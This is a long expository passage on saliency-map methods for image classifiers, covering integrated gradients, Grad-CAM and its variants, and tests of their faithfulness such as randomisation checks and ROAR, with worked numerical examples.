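The two attributions of 0.5 add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. This holds for any differentiable network, and for networks with ReLU units, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

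IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With 5 equal steps in the example, two of the five points have a gradient of 1, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96. Because completeness gives the correct total, users can check how close the approximation is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

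Completeness is limited evidence of faithfulness because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, which would stay the same if they were shuffled among the pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argue for their way of dividing the credit by setting two requirements. The first is that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Gradients satisfy this requirement, but DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that also compare an input with a baseline, don't. The second is that inputs that play identical roles and have the same values get equal attributions. In the example, a path that first raised x₁ from 0 to 1 and then x₂ would give x₁ all the credit, although the inputs are interchangeable. Among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always avoids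 this.

Sarpong and Commey point out that this strong result depends on fixing the kind of method in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable alternative, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be switched from the baseline to their actual values. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the alternative gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because the output is above 0 only if both inputs are, but it changes only with the smaller one.

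"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" takes its most convincing practical example from chemistry. The paper applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which they could confirm by examining the architecture. The flaw kept information about atoms and their bonds from mixing fully.

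### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's output at an input and its output at a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the method explains. The table shows this for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) with the input fixed at (1, 1).

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
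| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three results satisfy completeness. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output doesn't change along the path to (1, 1), so both inputs get zero attribution.

With the usual black baseline for images, black pixels never get any credit, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for gradient times input, where the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background even if the network correctly recognises it. A white baseline would allow the black ball to be highlighted, but white pixels would then get no credit.

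Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no meaningful content. A low score alone isn't enough, because tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and using that photograph as the baseline would put traces of the microscope into the map. For images, they suggest a black image or random noise, and note that black may give cleaner edges. For text, they use a vector of zeros for every word. This isn't valid text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

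Another solution is to average the results over several baselines. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the attributions then add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines. Averaging the first and last rows of the table gives 0.25 for each input. These add up to 0.5, which equals the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Averaging reduces the influence of any one colour, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

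The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also affects how the map looks. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph, so its edges can appear in the map even if the average gradients have none. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend comparing maps with and without this factor. This is sensible when judging a map by eye, because the clear outline of a dog may come from the photograph rather than the gradients. The version without the factor no longer satisfies completeness, so it can be used to check the original map but not to replace it.

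### Training the network for cleaner maps

If noisy maps come from a rapidly changing gradient, changing the network can also reduce the noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked better than either alone. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLU and max pooling with smoother functions, which made the gradients less noisy and improved a score for how well attributions predict the effect of changing the input.

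Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined adversarial training. For each training image, this method searches for a tiny change that makes the network's error as large as possible, and then trains the network on the changed image. They also added a block that blurs the feature maps after the network's first block of layers:

new maps = A + mix(blur(A))

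Here A is the original set of feature maps, and "mix" is a learned combination of the blurred ones. Adding the originals back preserves detail.

Their motivation comes from a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x) × w. If the input moves from x to x*, the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x* − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply H bends and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Flatter curves and smaller weights therefore give steadier maps. The argument is helpful as intuition, but it doesn't cover deep networks, and ReLU has a corner where H″ isn't defined.

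Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ten classes of larger photographs (ImageNette). The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. Concentration is 0 when all pixels have equal importance and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all of it. Instability, where lower is better, is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores, for small changes to the image that don't alter the predicted class.

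| Measure and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration, FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Concentration, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Concentration, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability, FMNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
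| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, especially on the two datasets of small images. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, and smoothing reduced the change further. But instability relative to the class scores increased on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed more than half of that increase on FMNIST and ImageNette and almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

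Bhusal and colleagues define instability as the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, which may partly explain why these results seem to contradict each other. Suppose a small change to an image alters the map by 20% and the class scores by 0.1, giving a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 10% and 0.04, the map is steadier, but the ratio rises to 2.5. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs less sensitive, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the maps change more.

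Replacing the original Gaussian blur with a simple average of neighbouring values lowered instability on ImageNette to 2.52, less than with ordinary training. But on CIFAR-10 it raised instability to 2.59, more than with adversarial training alone.

Bhusal and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels and measured the average drop in performance. A larger drop suggests a more faithful map. For plain gradients on ImageNette, the drop was 0.13 with either ordinary or adversarial training and 0.19 with adversarial training and smoothing combined. For integrated gradients on FMNIST, it was 0.32 with ordinary training and 0.28 with the combination. Most of their results support their conclusion that smoothing preserves faithfulness, but smoothing did not consistently improve it, even though the maps looked cleaner.

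The loss of accuracy is serious, particularly on ImageNette, where it was almost 30 percentage points. The cleaner maps also describe the retrained networks, so they can't show what the original, more accurate networks were using.

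## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Pixel-gradient saliency maps look noisy partly because the gradient passes back through every layer of the network. Class activation maps instead measure the importance of positions in the last convolutional layer. They are coarser and smoother, and they usually differ clearly between classes.

The last convolutional layer is useful to examine because its outputs have both a position and a fairly specific meaning. Its filters can respond to parts of objects, and a strong response in the top-left corner of a feature map still comes from roughly that part of the photograph. Fully connected layers then combine all the positions and lose this spatial information. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. They found that maps located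 objects progressively worse when made from earlier layers.

### Class activation maps

The original method, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average value. One fully connected layer then multiplies these averages by a set of weights for each class and adds them up. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and there are Z positions, the class score is

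S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Since this is only a weighted sum, the order of the two additions doesn't matter:

S = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

A class activation map is a weighted sum of the network's feature maps, and only the weights differ between classes. Suppose one feature map responds to ears and another to wheels, with values of 4 and 1 at some position. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1, the "dog" map has the value 2 − 1 = 1 there. If the weights for "car" are −0.5 and 2, the "car" map has the value −2 + 2 = 0. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and their map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

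The average of M over all positions exactly equals the class score, because Zhou and colleagues left out the constant term that networks usually add. The map therefore correctly divides the score among the positions of the last layer, but not among the pixels, since each position depends on a large area of the photograph.

Many networks of the time had several fully connected layers at the end and no average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They removed the final layers of the image networks AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, added a new convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. VGGnet's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The maps explain the rebuilt network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

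Larger final feature maps made localization more accurate. GoogLeNet's are 7 × 7, and Zhou and colleagues removed some layers to get 14 × 14. When they drew boxes around the highlighted regions for the network's five most likely classes, the error rate was 43.0% with the rebuilt network and 49.3% with the original. With a more elaborate way of choosing boxes, the rebuilt network's error rate on the test images was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps.

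### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues found a way to get the weights without rebuilding or retraining the network. Their method, Grad-CAM, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the last feature maps. It then averages the gradient over each map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

These averages serve as the weights. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and keeps only the positive part:

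map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α_K A_K)

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolating between its values. The whole method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Suppose a layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps. The first is 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its gradients average 0.5. The second is 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and its gradients average −0.25.

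| Position | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.25 | Sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heatmap would be bright in the top-left part of the photograph and fade towards the other three corners.

In a network with average pooling and one fully connected layer, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position of a feature map, so Grad-CAM gives the same picture as a class activation map with the negative values removed. For other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation because it treats everything after the feature maps as linear and gives every position in a map the same weight.

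Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, including an answer to a question about a photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with occlusion. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation maps and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. Its correlation was the highest of the three but still weak, so Grad-CAM and occlusion often rank regions differently.

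### What a Grad-CAM map leaves out

A 7 × 7 map of a 224 × 224 photograph has one value for every 32 × 32 block of pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smoother but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which even their 14 × 14 maps missed some bicycles, probably because the frames were so thin. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. This gives sharp lines inside the right region, but guided backpropagation can hide real negative effects.

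The positive part also leaves out evidence against the class. In the 2 × 2 example, the bottom-right cell lowers the score, but its final value is 0, the same as for the two cells with no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU because without it, the error rate for boxes drawn from the maps rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. To see the evidence against a class, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients, which would give the bottom-right cell 0.5 and the others 0. This is easy to do, and anyone investigating a wrong prediction should look at both maps.

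Sometimes a heatmap has no positive values left. In their study of silicon wafers, Jia and colleagues got heatmaps that were zero everywhere, mostly for wafers in the "None" class. Perhaps a class defined by the absence of a pattern has no particular region to highlight.

Software usually rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so its brightness doesn't show how much evidence there is for a class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people wouldn't notice, but the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a convincing map for a class is no evidence that the network gave that class a high probability.

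### When averaging the gradient misleads

A feature map's average gradient can differ a lot from the gradient where the map is active. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places that did not raise the score.

Suppose the gradients of the first map in the example are −0.2 at the top left and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 elsewhere. Those of the second are 0.3 at the bottom right and −0.5, −0.5 and −0.3 elsewhere. The averages are still 0.5 and −0.25, so the Grad-CAM map doesn't change. But if the network ends in one fully connected layer without pooling, these gradients are its weights, and apart from a constant the score is

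S = 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.4

The top-left cell lowered the score by 0.2 and the bottom-right cell raised it by 0.6. Grad-CAM highlights the wrong one.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient before adding the maps:

map = ReLU(Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ ⊙ Aₖ)

This gives 0.6 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The calculation is the same as gradient times input, but applied to feature maps instead of pixels. Draelos and Carin prove that, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, this calculation highlights only the positions that raised the class score.

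In experiments with everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's regions were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one photograph, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the network had recognised "potted plant" from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the image. Most people would probably have found Grad-CAM's smoother map more sensible.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of networks with average pooling and one fully connected layer, such as the common ResNet family, because the gradient is the same at every position within a channel. In networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG networks, HiResCAM still avoids averaging the gradients, but its guarantee no longer applies.

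### The main variants

In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on methods of this kind. Most of the methods still combine feature maps or similar internal values, but differ in how they choose the weights, the layer or the output to explain.

| Variant | Aim | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Cover several objects of the same class | Gives more weight to positions with positive gradients | Still uses the coarse last layer |
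| LayerCAM | Finer detail | Uses the positive gradient at each position and combines early and late layers | Depends on how the layers are combined |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | Avoid zero gradients from saturation | Adds up results along a path from a baseline | More computation, and a choice of path |
| Score-CAM | Avoid gradients | Masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight | One run of the network per feature map |
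| Ablation-CAM | Avoid gradients | Removes each feature map and measures the drop in the score | Many runs of the network |
| Finer-CAM | Separate similar classes | Explains the difference between two class scores | Depends on the class chosen for comparison |

LayerCAM solves two of Grad-CAM's problems by preserving how the gradient varies within a map and adding detail from earlier layers. But it uses only positive gradients, so it still can't show evidence against a class.

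Finer-CAM is helpful when classes share most of their features. A map for one bird species can highlight its wings and beak even though a second species has them too. Finer-CAM instead explains the difference between the two species' scores, which emphasises features that distinguish them, such as a coloured patch. Eshghi and colleagues report that this helped Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM locate distinguishing parts better.

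Score-CAM gets its weights by running the network on masked copies of the image, but a layer with 512 feature maps needs about 512 runs. Some newer methods need much less computation. ReciproCAM, which alters positions in the feature maps instead of masking the image, was 148 times faster than Score-CAM in its developers' tests.

Newer variants of Grad-CAM aren't always better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on sign-language photographs. In a deletion test, Grad-CAM scored 0.081, Grad-CAM++ 0.110 and random maps 0.211 (lower is better). When the researchers started with a blurred image and restored the most important pixels first, Grad-CAM scored 0.888 and Grad-CAM++ 0.774 (higher is better). Grad-CAM++ was less faithful by these measures even though its maps looked more precise, marking the fingers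 tightly where Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings.

### Comparisons with other kinds of map

The network in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) produces Grad-CAM maps for every class in one forward pass. Each class has its own group of about six feature maps in the last layer, and the average of the group gives the class its score. The gradient of a class's score is therefore a positive constant for its own maps and zero for all others, so the Grad-CAM map is the average of the group. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 83.4% for a ResNet-18 with standard training.

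Farvardin and Chapman then removed a growing share of the pixels, in an order set by each map, and measured the network's accuracy. They describe removing the most salient pixels first but discuss the results as if they had removed the least salient first, treating high accuracy as success. They compared their maps with Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion. Since their maps are identical to Grad-CAM's at the last layer, this amounts to a test of Grad-CAM against the other two.

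| Share of pixels removed | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | RISE and occlusion did best and even raised the accuracy |
| 40–60% | All the methods did about equally well |
| Above 60% | Grad-CAM and the network's own maps did better than occlusion |

The paper gives curves instead of summary scores, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that RISE and occlusion had an early advantage because they can assign negative values to regions. In one photograph of a shipping crate, a trash can pushed the network towards the wrong label. Removing such a region can correct a prediction, but Grad-CAM can't rank it below an irrelevant patch of background because it gives both zero.

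Coarseness affects these comparisons too. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) tested several methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.492 |
| RISE | 0.132 | 0.499 |
| Occlusion | 0.107 | 0.255 |
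| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.237 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.131 | 0.377 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.106 | 0.400 |

Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score and almost the best insertion score. Blurring the SmoothGrad maps more than doubled their insertion score, although it added no information about the network. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in insertion may therefore come from the smoothness of its maps, since the network can recognise something in a whole restored patch but not in scattered pixels.

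Finer maps tend to score better on deletion tests, where lower is better. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) presents a method that works back through the layers and keeps more spatial detail. It scored 0.164 on bird photographs, compared with 0.409 for the best Grad-CAM-type method. But Score-CAM's smooth maps overlapped best with the birds' outlines. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) consider removing single pixels poorly suited to such coarse maps, and remove whole regions instead.

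## Tests of saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to explain a particular network, so it should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests, which some popular methods failed.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers and compared the new map with the original. They randomised either the layers one after another, from the class scores down towards the pixels, or only one layer. They randomised their main network, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

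In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise the labels. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel values, calculated once with the signs and once with absolute values. The choice matters because randomising the weights can flip signs. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values. For ImageNet, the paper also measured structural similarity, which compares the maps patch by patch, and how similar the edges in the maps were.

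| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more fragmented |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signed ranking lost almost at once, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still highlighted |
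| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. But the result for Grad-CAM depends partly on the measure used. On Inception v3, its structural similarity stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. When they gave every layer random weights, the saliency map was practically indistinguishable from the original, so a doctor couldn't have told from it whether the network had learned anything.

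They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. People expect to find the evidence for "bird" along the bird's outline, so they could easily mistake a picture of edges for an explanation.

### Why guided backpropagation barely changes

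Convolution alone can make a gradient map show edges, even with random weights. Suppose a filter slides over the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, multiplies each neighbouring pair by two weights and adds the products. The results pass through a rectifier, and the score is the sum of its outputs. With weights of −1 and 1, the gradients of the four middle pixels are 0, −1, 1 and 0. With random weights of −0.4 and 0.9, they are 0, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. In both cases, the gradients change at the edge and stay constant in the flat areas. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a one-layer network with a 3 × 3 filter. For a given filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby rectifiers are on, which is the same throughout a uniform area.

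In a deeper network with random weights, positive and negative signals partly cancel in the plain gradient, which then looks something like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals. Suppose four rectifiers are on at one place in the image and pass signals of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.6 to the same pixel. The plain gradient is −0.2, and guided backpropagation gives 0.8. With new random weights in the layers above, the signals might be −0.3, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4. The plain gradient changes to 0.2, while guided backpropagation gives 1.0. Where the rectifiers are off, both give 0. The guided map therefore stays bright wherever the image activates the filters, almost regardless of the weights above. This fits a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, which suggests that guided backpropagation recovers part of the input image.

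Integrated gradients keeps the outline of the object for a different reason, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in its formula. Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed this factor and randomised an Inception network again. Without it, the structural similarity to the original map was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step on.

They got a different result for BERT on film reviews. Integrated gradients changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, with or without the factor. A word's score is the sum over the many entries of its vector, where positive and negative values can cancel. These entries also have no visible structure like the edges in a photograph. So a method's failure on images doesn't show that it will fail on text.

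### Objections to the randomisation tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images may have determined the results. For a picture of a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might do the same because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike because of the task, not the explanation method.

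They therefore designed tasks for which they knew where the evidence was. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of five classes, which included espresso, with a photograph from another group, which included baboon. The label always came from the first group. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In their examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network highlighted both halves. In another task, they added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each.

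This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The evidence is mainly example maps, the kind Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but here the correct regions were known in advance. The tasks were easy for a saliency method, since it only had to highlight one of two separate objects. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a map that is independent of it.

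Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation tests can rank saliency methods in the wrong order. They tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the 30 most salient regions in each, one after another, with blurred copies. By this measure, guided backpropagation was clearly more faithful than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all of which had done better in the randomisation tests.

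Noisy saliency maps do well in a randomisation test because the test rewards low similarity between maps. Structural similarity depends on how two maps vary together, and unrelated noise maps don't vary together. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get a nearly perfect score, and noise also raises the score of plain gradients.

Randomising the upper layers doesn't change everything. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the class score can't depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times another and both get random weights, the smaller one's contribution exceeds the larger one's only about 3% of the time when the larger one's is positive. Networks with skip connections, which carry values around a layer, change even less. Suppose 5 points of a class score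 of 6 come through the skip connection and 1 through the layer's weights. Randomising the weights affects only the 1 point, so a faithful map should stay mostly the same. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-34, where the class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated.

They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank two methods that both respond. This seems right, but the original warning still applies. Their argument about unchanged lower layers can't explain the bone X-ray result, because every layer in that network was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might apply to it, since an X-ray of a hand shows little except the hand. Anyone who wants to use guided backpropagation for such a network would have to check it on a task where the location of the evidence is known.

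### Shifting the pixel values

In randomisation tests, researchers change the network and check whether the map changes too. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) instead changed the numbers that represent the image, kept the network's behaviour the same and checked whether the map also stayed the same.

They added a constant vector m to every image and adjusted the constant term in the first layer to cancel it:

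b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The second network then gives the same output for every shifted image as the first gives for the original. For example, let the first network compute S = 2x₁ + x₂, with white as 1 and black as 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes white 0 and black −1, so the second network must compute S = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3. The table shows the attributions for an image made of a white pixel followed by a black one.

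| | First network, input (1, 0) | Second network, input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input gave different maps, and integrated gradients gave identical ones only with a black baseline. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it was averaging did.

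They then shifted every image by adding a faint checkerboard, which made the black baseline fail too. The checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps, although it had no effect on the predictions. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

Whether integrated gradients fails this test depends on the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the input, the maps stay identical, because the method uses only the difference between the two along the path. In the table, a baseline of zeros is black for the first network and white for the second, so the two explanations compare the image with different reference images. After the checkerboard shift, the original baseline corresponds to the checkerboard itself, not to an evenly black image.

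The test therefore shows that a fixed rule, such as "use zeros" or "use the darkest value", doesn't always give a baseline without information. It doesn't refute integrated gradients with a baseline chosen for the encoding in use. Relying on a fixed rule is a practical problem because image networks often receive pixels with the average already subtracted, so zeros stand for a medium grey. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but might not notice a similar error in text or audio.

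### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction, which neither of the previous tests does. Their score is usually the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed or restored, starting with the most important.

Suppose two maps explain the same photograph:

| Pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
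|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Probability, second map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The first map has the better deletion score, since removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers the probability sooner.

As with deleted words, the probability may drop only because the damaged image is unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

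### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The lower the model's accuracy after the features a map ranks highest are removed, the better the map's score. A first trial used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained after each removal, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

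They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets: ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs. They trained five networks on each damaged dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than an edge detector. They fell furthest behind the random ranking at 90% removal, where they were within about 4 to 5 percentage points of each other.

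Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random, but two variants of it did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradients in four noisy copies are 3, −3, 3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and both variants give it 9. Squaring the gradients without using noisy copies helped only slightly.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not a map's faithfulness to the original one, so these results are weaker evidence against the basic methods than they seem. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces, and a map correctly highlights the face. A new network trained on images without the faces can learn to use the fur and paws, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and the map would get a poor score despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant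 information, and test several levels of removal because they expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

The shape of the removed area also has a large effect. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle from bird photographs. Neither method uses information about any network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

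| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels gets a far better ROAR score than removing scattered pixels, although neither choice explains the network's predictions. This is because a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps, which improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though blurring can't add information about the network.

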